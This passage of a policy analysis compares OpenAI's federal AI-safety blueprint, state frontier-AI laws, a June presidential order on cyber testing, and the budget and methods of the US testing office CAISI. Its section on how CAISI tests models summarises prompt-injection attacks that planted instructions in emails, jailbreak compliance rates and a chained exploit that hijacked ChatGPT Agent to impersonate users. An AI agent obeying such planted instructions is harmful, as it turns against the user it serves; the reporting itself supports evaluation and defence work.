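OpenAI would require developers to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal employees. The states ask developers to describe such protections in their frameworks and then follow them. OpenAI would also widen whistleblower protection. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas OpenAI refers to employees in general. An accountant who discovered that Heron's developer had paid for a faked test would be covered by OpenAI's wording, but under the two state acts might have to rely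 on general whistleblower law.

Liability is the least developed of the duties. OpenAI says that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbour protects a company from legal claims if it has met certain conditions, such as passing an audit, and OpenAI's wording would still allow a narrower one. Khan says that Congress would have to decide how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the federal rules protects a developer completely or only counts in its favour. She also objects to tying liability to severe harm, because other liability rules usually ask whether a company behaved carelessly, regardless of how much damage it caused.

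These choices matter because the fines are small. Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can seek fines in court, and the highest fine is $3 million. OpenAI might soon be worth $1 trillion, and $3 million is 0.0003% of that. Mowshowitz doubts that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own and wants the government to be able to force compliance.

### Independent assessments and recursive self-improvement

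Besides the audits, OpenAI proposes periodic technical assessments for developers above certain capability thresholds. An auditor would check whether Heron's developer kept its promises, while an assessor would examine Heron itself, the more capable models the developer uses internally, and the systems it uses to monitor them. CAISI would set the standards, certify the assessors, give some of them grants and receive their findings.

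The states already require large developers to send officials a summary of their own assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Having an outsider assess those risks would be clearly better than relying on a developer's summary of its own assessments, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the outside assessments would happen or whether anyone outside government would see the results.

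Khan questions whether private assessors are the right choice. The government uses them to check cloud computing services because there are too many for it to check itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might start sooner and would not depend on developers for fees. This is persuasive, although the same scarce experts would then have to do both the assessments and the pre-release evaluations. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable if the number of models grew.

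OpenAI's first priority for the assessments is recursive self-improvement, which it says could become the defining governance challenge of the coming decade. CAISI would work with developers, academics, national security agencies and foreign partners to develop ways to measure it. Developers would send CAISI their measurements, certified assessors would check them, and CAISI would advise policymakers on whether more safeguards were needed. OpenAI does not propose any result that would automatically trigger action.

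An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to choose a measure. A research project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 30 writing code and 70 running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI then makes the coding ten times faster:

- coding: 30 ÷ 10 = 3 days
- everything else: 70 days
- whole project: 73 days, or about 1.4 times as fast as before

A developer could truthfully report a tenfold gain or a gain of 37%. If a later model also halves the other 70 days, the project takes 38 days and runs about 2.6 times as fast as it did originally, but the coding measure doesn't change. Officials who watched only coding speed would be alarmed too early and then miss the bigger change.

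Khan's concern about industry influence on CAISI's methods is greatest for the measurement of recursive self-improvement (RSI): "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." Developers would also supply the data, and a developer that wanted to avoid new rules would favour whichever measure rose last.

OpenAI's plan includes some protection, since academics and other agencies would take part and assessors would check the figures. Khan would add the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its decision. CAISI could also collect several measures, so that less would depend on any single choice.

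### When state law would stop

Khan's most serious objection is that preemption can take effect the day a president signs a law, whereas she expects the measurements, evaluation methods and certified assessors to take years. Suppose Congress enacted OpenAI's plan in March 2027 with immediate preemption, and CAISI certified its first assessors in 2029. California's existing duties would end in March 2027, and Illinois's audits, due from January 2028, would never begin. Developers could spend two years with fewer binding duties than they have now.

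OpenAI says that Congress should preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". If "in place" means that the framework is working, there would be no gap between the state and federal rules. If it only means that the framework has been enacted, there could be a long one. Congress could remove the doubt by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement starts. Transparency reports could move to the federal level quickly, and audits and assessments would follow later.

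The state laws already contain another solution. If federal rules are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, including on audits, state officials must designate them. A developer could then declare that it will comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules, and it would violate Illinois law if it broke them. California and New York have similar arrangements for incident reports only. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but a state attorney general could still act if the federal government didn't.

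That would help with one of Mowshowitz's main worries about preemption, that federal officials might not enforce the new rules or might enforce them selectively. But it would give developers less certainty than preemption, because a state could still change its law or decide that the federal rules were no longer good enough.

Mowshowitz also fears that Congress would water down state laws that are already weak compromises, bar states from going further and then never return to the subject. He would accept a ban on state rules that duplicate federal ones on audits, frameworks and transparency, but is wary of preempting all state rules on frontier risk.

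Recent history supports the narrower version. By the end of 2025, California and New York had both passed their laws, and neither required audits. If Congress had adopted the provisions those laws shared and preempted the states then, Illinois could not have added the audits that OpenAI now wants for the whole country. A time limit on preemption would reduce this risk. A House draft released the same week as the blueprint would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

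### The case for a single national rule

Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce, confuse consumers and use up money that developers, especially small ones, could spend on safety. Lawyers disagree about whether the patchwork exists yet. Levi and colleagues say Illinois has added to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states using the same basic template.

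The differences between the state laws look manageable for now. The clearest is the incident deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. But a developer that reports within 72 hours will usually satisfy all three states. The point about small companies is also weak for these laws, because the framework and audit requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer of a frontier model mainly has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents.

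The argument is stronger as a prediction. State legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending in March 2025, when OpenAI was already asking for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). That figure includes all AI bills, while the blueprint would preempt only laws about frontier risks. Still, a few more states with their own definitions and audit rules could make compliance much harder without making any model safer.

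A federal law would also cover more people directly. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and incident reports go to a state office that isn't required to pass them on. People in Ohio can read the frameworks that developers publish, but Ohio officials may not learn of an accident. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker, too, said when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, though he blamed special interests for their failure to do so.

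Lehane adds that states should not make national security decisions for the whole country or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts can do better. California and Illinois accept a version of this reasoning, since both laws stop cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier developers. This is a good argument for federal testing, which may need classified information about weapons. It is a much weaker argument for preempting state whistleblower protections or fines for false statements, which a state can enforce without any classified information.

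## The White House's voluntary review and how OpenAI's paper differs

While OpenAI was asking Congress for a federal testing law, President Trump set up a testing scheme without one. Section 3 of the June order contains the whole scheme, which covers only models' hacking and cyberdefence abilities.

### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order gave 60 days to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, to design the scheme. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who would act through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The text of the order on the White House website does not mention CAISI, the NIST office that was already testing models.

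The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, would almost certainly exceed that threshold. Heron's developer might never see the tests, because the agencies only have to share their assessments "as appropriate".

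The NSA's director then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. Commerce helps design the test but is not on that list, so it has no guaranteed say in the decision on Heron. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA may designate a model whose developer never asked. Even if the NSA did so, the developer would not have to hand the model over.

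If the developer agrees, the government gets access to the model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the developer's secrets and limit how officials use it. The order does not require officials to write a report, recommend safeguards or even finish a test. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported the day before the planned May signing that the draft put off deciding what to do if a model failed the vetting, and the signed order doesn't settle this either.

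Finally, the government and the developer together choose which "trusted partners" get the model early to strengthen their defenses. Water utilities, for example, could use Heron to find and repair flaws in their own control systems before the public, including any attackers, could use it.

Early access is also commercially valuable. A commentary on the May draft in Lawfare warns that officials could use the choice of partners to pick winners and losers, and that companies left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Its writers still think the cyber threat is serious enough to justify the risk. The White House's fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". But the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and provides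 no way to settle disagreements about them.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government would get models up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes this correctly. Many reports instead counted the 30 days back from the public release. California Insider and The Next Web both did so in June, and Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the government could review models for up to 30 days "before they launch".

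Suppose Heron's developer plans to give the model to water utilities on 1 August and to the public on 1 September. Under the order, the government could get Heron as early as 2 July, 61 days before the public release. On the common reading, it would get Heron on 2 August, a day after the utilities.

Officials may therefore have considerably more time before a public release than the reports suggested. The extra time depends on how long the partner stage lasts, and the order sets no length for it. If a developer skipped this stage and released Heron to everybody at once, the agencies would presumably count from the public release, and the common reading would be correct in practice.

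In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center criticizes the order, doubting that testers and developers could agree on a model's flaws and how to fix them within 30 days. The extra month of partner access would roughly double the time for repairs, though the order doesn't specify whether the government keeps its own access during that month.

### What section 3(c) rules out

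The final clause of section 3 reassured the industry. Under 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause covers development as well as release, so officials could not use section 3 to require developers to get a licence before training a model.

Section 3(c) of the order means that section 3 gives officials no new power to require licences, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March and remained influential afterwards, overstated this when he wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models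 on 12 June. A developer could not enforce 3(c) in court either, because section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Critics attacked the voluntary scheme as too weak or not truly voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction", according to Lennett. Thierer expects open-ended orders to give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. Both criticisms could be right, because a scheme can be too weak to stop a reckless developer and still give officials influence over a cautious one. The Brennan Center thinks developers could legally go ahead over the government's objections but would know they risked legal and financial retaliation.

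### From Mythos to the June order

The Trump administration first removed Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models, as Semafor noted. Its attitude changed after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Anthropic held back the full public release and let a limited group of companies and organisations use the model to look for flaws. The June order's use of trusted partners closely resembles this arrangement.

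In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Some of Trump's allies then proposed better ways to get such models to trusted cybersecurity experts.

Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval on 6 May. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the White House was studying an order to give developers "a clear roadmap" for models that might create vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reported that he expected the process to apply first to Mythos. Taken literally, his comparison meant that models would need approval before release. But Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) reports that chief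 of staff Susie Wiles played it down inside the administration. The draft order that leaked later that month also contained nearly the same clause against licensing as the signed order.

The draft would have given the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners, but only if the developer agreed. The Next Web later wrongly called this review "mandatory". Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days instead of 90, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

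Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation". Axios also reported that Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied helping to persuade Trump and said he still didn't know what the order contained, according to The Standard.

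Sacks's objection is the best documented. The Decoder reported that he first signalled he could accept the draft, but then worried that voluntary reviews would become mandatory in practice and that future administrations would abuse them. OpenAI supported the May order, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Altman's praise for the June version was therefore consistent with the company's earlier position.

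Very little had changed in the text. The White House cut the period from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, where the draft had gone directly to NIST's director. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had prevailed on the delay but lost the larger dispute. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. He had also held off people who wanted to make the scheme mandatory, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

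Sacks had a point about delay. Lawfare cites six model releases in a recent three-month span. If all six had been covered models and the government had used its full time with each, it would have had about six models under review at any moment under the May draft and about two under the June order. The May draft would also have required each developer to finish its model three months before even its first partners could use it.

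Sacks's account of the order's scope is less well supported. He wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out small updates to existing models. The order contains no such limit. If a modest update took a model past the threshold, the NSA could designate it. Once ordinary new models became as good at hacking as Mythos, a threshold fixed at that level would cover nearly all of them.

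### The order and the blueprint compared

Politico drew the contrast between the two documents on 3 June, the day of Altman's meetings. The main differences are these:

| | The June order | OpenAI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, once CAISI is ready |
| Who leads? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | CAISI, a civilian office |
| Which risks? | Cyber only | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats, loss of control, recursive self-improvement |
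| Who learns the results? | Classified benchmark, with assessments shared "as appropriate" | The public, because developers must disclose the findings and their response |
| When does the government get the model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Before public release, with a deadline set by law |
| Who chooses the other early users? | The government and the developer together | The developer |
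| What is the legal basis? | A presidential order | An act of Congress |
| Can the tester stop a release? | No | No |

The difference in which risks are covered could matter as much as whether testing is voluntary or mandatory. A second hypothetical model, Egret, is poor at hacking but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Egret would not become a covered frontier model under the order, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that greatly accelerated AI research but was not unusually good at breaking into computers would not be covered either.

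OpenAI would probably want CAISI to test both, but its wording is loose. In the paragraph on mandatory evaluation, OpenAI says only that CAISI should assess "frontier capabilities". The list of risks comes from other parts of the paper, including the statement of the framework's purpose. Congress would have to write the list into the testing requirement to be sure that the requirement covers Egret.

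Results reach different people under the two plans. Under the order, a water utility outside the group of trusted partners might hear nothing about Heron's abilities before the public release. The utility would eventually learn something about them under OpenAI's plan.

An order is also easier to undo than a law. A later president could revoke Trump's scheme as quickly as Trump removed the Biden-era reviews, and Trump could change it himself. This is partly why OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent. In its blueprint, the company calls for "durable institutions" that go beyond voluntary commitments.

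Despite all this, the two plans agree on the question that Altman took to Congress. Neither lets the tester refuse a release.

The administration and OpenAI give different reasons for stopping there. The White House science office wrote that overseeing every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", in a post quoted by NewsBusters. The White House fact sheet says the private sector leads the world in AI, so the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Both are arguments against compulsion in general, so they would also count against OpenAI's mandatory test.

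OpenAI accepts mandatory review and objects only to letting the government block a release. It wants several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". But it also says that no one company should decide the pace of AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a developer that is allowed to release Heron against CAISI's advice is making one of those decisions alone. OpenAI answers that democratic governments would set the rules within which developers decide.

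### Whether the NSA or CAISI should lead

Administration officials had argued for weeks over who should test models before Trump chose the NSA. One person called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials opposed it. The final order does not create the centre, but it gives Commerce a smaller role than the NSA.

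One argument for involving the NSA is that its staff break into foreign networks and help protect American ones, so they are well placed to judge whether a model is a serious hacking tool. They can also compare the model's methods with classified information about real attacks. The NSA was testing Mythos before Trump signed anything, according to people cited in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

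Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in that article that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools". This is a good argument for giving the agency access to Heron, but a weaker one for letting it decide which models need scrutiny. The NSA spies on foreign computers, so it has its own uses for Heron and might want some of the flaws Heron finds to stay unrepaired. The order allows for limits on how officials use a model but leaves the details to the voluntary framework. According to Fortune, the administration finished that framework in August without publishing it. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

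There is some justification for secrecy in cyber testing, because a published benchmark could give attackers ideas or let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But a classified benchmark makes it hard for developers to predict which models the NSA will want to see, a worry Lehane raised in the interview quoted by SiliconANGLE. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask about unfinished models, though the answer may not include reasons.

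The public would learn even less. Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, points out that intelligence agencies classify their work by default and answer mainly to congressional intelligence committees. Their job is to protect the United States, not people who use American models elsewhere. On this view, a secret NSA test does not count as a safety review, because outsiders cannot tell what the agency looked for or whether the developer fixed anything.

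CAISI's main advantage is that it was already testing AI models. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI, according to NIST. Görgen counts 40 pre-release evaluations by CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was therefore wrong to describe the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. Some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's existing job to a new group, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

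Lehane made the same case for OpenAI, citing CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and its relationships with developers. OpenAI naturally prefers a tester it knows, but the argument doesn't depend on its interests, because a new team at another agency would need time to negotiate access, set up protections for trade secrets and learn how each company's models work.

CAISI can also publish its test results, which makes them useful to people without security clearances. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, gave an example in a June letter to the White House (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses, and businesses could use these evaluations to avoid unsafe products. In the letter, Budd also praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and asked the administration to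 let CAISI and the NSA work together.

That is probably the best arrangement, and both documents are closer to it than the quarrel suggests. The order requires consultation with NIST. OpenAI wants CAISI to have access to classified computers and to borrow staff and data from national security agencies immediately. The NSA could run the most sensitive hacking tests while CAISI tested for other dangers and published whatever was safe to release. The two sides would still disagree about who makes the final decision. Under the order, the NSA's director could decide that Heron was not a covered model even if CAISI's scientists were alarmed by it.

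The reported weaknesses of the other agencies in the order strengthen OpenAI's case for CAISI. The Brennan Center says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also says the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

The openness that makes CAISI attractive has proved easy to suspend, however. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the office to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, PBS News reported.

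OpenAI's proposed law would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. This would make the office harder to abolish, but a president could still tell that official to keep CAISI's reports secret. The plan's requirement that developers publish the findings themselves offers more protection, because the findings would still become public if CAISI were silenced, unless the government also classified them.

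## The Commerce Department's capacity to test AI models

Altman was asking Congress to enlarge CAISI, a very small office. It received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and no law required it to exist. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually have a deadline for testing the most capable American models, and developers could release any model it had not finished testing by then.

### From safety institute to standards centre

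The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. NIST develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies, so the institute needed developers' cooperation from the start. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing programme in May 2026.

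Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had by then removed the word "safety" from the office's name, announcing it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop read the new name as a sign that the administration wanted rapid development, but found that the office's main role, evaluating models' capabilities and weaknesses, was largely unchanged. Its mandate did shift towards national security and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to have a much larger budget.

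Lutnick also gave CAISI the task of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This task can conflict with testing. If CAISI published an alarming report on an American model, European regulators could cite it to justify the kind of rule that CAISI was supposed to oppose.

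Lutnick had already taken OpenAI's side on the question Altman raised in 2026. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, he said that people wanted somewhere to go to find out whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

The office had a weak legal basis. Commerce created it by administrative decision and could rename, reorganise or close it in the same way. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks, but IFP points out that they are worded as things agencies "should" do and are not binding. Congress had recognised CAISI mainly by funding it. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. That wording set no minimum for CAISI.

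CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. OpenAI's paper appeared weeks after the firing and probably not long before the resignation.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI first needs access to the model it will test. A developer can let CAISI use a model before release, and CAISI can download a model whose weights are already public. Testers then choose tasks that resemble the harm they are worried about, such as breaking into a practice network.

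Testing a model reliably takes a lot of manual work. As IFP explains, a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through tasks in steps. A model that fails a hacking task with one set of tools may succeed with another, so testers have to try several before concluding that it lacks the ability. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it passed by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was faulty.

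CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, is an example of a test that did not need the developer's cooperation. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The gap in ability was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

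The security results were more striking. In one set of tests, CAISI had the models do ordinary jobs as agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they would read. An agent sorting somebody's email, for example, might open a message with instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. CAISI also tried openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

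These numbers are useful to a business choosing between the models, but they are less useful for judging how safe the American ones are. Large developers have probably trained their models to resist common jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would try less common ones. CAISI also had a mandate to study foreign competitors, and this report favoured American companies. Publishing equally blunt results about GPT-5 would have been a harder test of the office's independence.

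OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws the company had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. With OpenAI's help, CAISI's staff studied the system before its July launch and then attacked the released version.

At first the flaws looked useless because OpenAI's other protections seemed to block any exploit. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. This let them control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

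This is good evidence for the cooperative testing that Altman wanted Congress to expand, since OpenAI acted quickly without an order. But OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to close a hole that let strangers impersonate its customers. If CAISI found that Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, was too dangerous for general release, the developer would lose sales by acting on the advice. CAISI also found the working attack after the product was public, so a pre-release evaluation that ended on launch day might have missed it.

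### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ, largely because they count different things. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP adds half of the loan to the 2026 appropriation, for a total of about $15 million.

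When Altman made his request, the administration had already asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026) gave NIST's advisers those figures in June, in *NIST Budget Update*. IFP puts the request at $27 million. The extra money was for testing commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese models and assessing AI progress.

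The same request would shrink the rest of NIST. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, including CAISI's extra $17 million, would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Other NIST scientists might reasonably resent CAISI's increase, and CAISI depends on some of them for work on standards.

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what the office needs. Its researchers listed the tasks in the AI Action Plan, talked to members of leading evaluation organisations, and worked out the cost of two versions of CAISI:

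- A limited office, at $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of new models for the main risks and write baseline standards. It would have to drop many secondary tasks.
- A fully equipped office, at $84 million, could carry out the whole list, with more frequent tests and closer work with intelligence agencies.

The administration's request would therefore pay for roughly the limited version. The administration prepared it before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how good models had become at hacking, and might have asked for more a few months later. IFP's estimate also warrants some caution, since evaluation organisations could gain contracts and influence from a larger CAISI.

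Gates and Szakal's presentation includes no staff numbers or computing capacity for CAISI, but IFP's cost model gives a rough idea of how many people each budget could support. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and the government's own running costs. It then adds 10% for other overhead and, on top of that total, 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore needs a budget of

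$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

Dividing each budget by that figure gives these approximate staff sizes.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | about 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | about 33 |
| $20 million | House committee's bill | about 44 |
| $28 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | about 62 |
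| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped office | about 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte-Trahan draft | about 220 |

These estimates depend on the mix of jobs, because senior researchers cost more than the average and administrators cost less. In the earlier example of 30 models a year, CAISI needed six teams to test nearly all of them within a 30-day deadline. With ten people each, those teams would cost about $27 million, almost everything the administration requested, and nobody would be left to write new tests, certify independent assessors or measure recursive self-improvement.

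Writing the tests costs more than running them. IFP's full version sets aside $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. IFP expects a finished set of tests to last many years before needing major changes, which would let CAISI move staff from writing tests to running them. This seems optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and models have been improving fast enough for that to happen within a year or two.

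Britain already spends about as much as IFP recommends. CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News, so the British budget is roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of total government spending. Comparing the budgets directly is more useful, because testing Heron costs about the same in either country.

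The $100 million comes from a draft law by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would authorise that sum for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CAISI could then afford slightly more than IFP's full version, and its budget would be somewhat larger than the British institute's.

### The resources OpenAI asked for

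OpenAI makes five requests for CAISI in its blueprint, and the first includes money. The other four concern the director's rank, hiring, help from security agencies and classified computers. OpenAI wants all five met before CAISI takes on significant new duties.

The first request also includes a permanent legal basis for CAISI. A law would make the office harder to abolish and could define its duties. It would probably also help recruitment, since an engineer is more likely to leave a good job for an office that will still exist in two years. But a law wouldn't guarantee a budget. Congress normally authorises a sum in one law and provides the money through a separate appropriation, so CAISI could become permanent and still have only $10 million a year.

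OpenAI proposes that CAISI's director report to a Cabinet-level official. NIST's director currently stands between CAISI's director and the Commerce Secretary, and CAISI needs help from much more powerful organisations. If CAISI wanted to borrow six virus specialists from the Department of Energy, a request from the Secretary would carry more weight than one from an office within NIST. OpenAI also proposes that the White House coordinate staff and support from other agencies.

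OpenAI wants CAISI to have hiring authority similar to that of CHIPS for America, the Commerce programme that subsidises semiconductor factories, so that it can recruit technical staff quickly and pay them competitively. OpenAI also proposes temporary "tours of duty" for experienced AI researchers and engineers, who could spend a couple of years testing models without committing to a government career.

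The fourth request is for people and data from the agencies that study cyberattacks and weapons. Under its 2025 mission, CAISI is already supposed to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI wants those agencies to be required to support evaluations and provide staff and data immediately.

"Immediately" is ambitious. Khan notes that CAISI's staff would need security clearances, and that agencies outside Commerce have no working channel for passing secret material to a Commerce evaluation. She suspects that sharing the intelligence could be harder than gathering it. An agency might also have good reasons to refuse to share. If it learned about a foreign weapons programme from a spy, a test question based on that information could reveal the spy to anyone who saw it.

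This is also why CAISI needs classified computers. Suppose testers want to know whether Egret, the imagined model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, can work out a method that the government keeps secret. They can't send classified questions to the developer's ordinary servers, because that would reveal the secrets to the company. Egret has to run inside a classified system, so its developer must either allow a copy of the weights into that system or use a commercial provider approved for secret work.

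OpenAI would accept dedicated equipment, an arrangement with another agency or a contract with a commercial provider. Borrowing another agency's machines would be quicker and cheaper than building new ones, but CAISI would have to wait its turn while its own deadline was running. Khan considers classified computing a prerequisite for frontier evaluation and a substantial purchasing and security project.

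Classified tests would also make it harder for developers to publish the findings, which OpenAI wants them to do. Egret's developer might have only a few employees with the clearance to read the full result, and it could not publish the most worrying part. CAISI would have to write a version specific enough to be useful without revealing the method or the government's secret.

Ordinary computing is a smaller problem because CAISI runs models and doesn't train them, which Khan describes as comparatively cheap. IFP's $84 million budget supports this, with less than $6 million going to computing. Khan thinks that with a budget of about $100 million, CAISI's main constraints would be expert staff and the classified systems.

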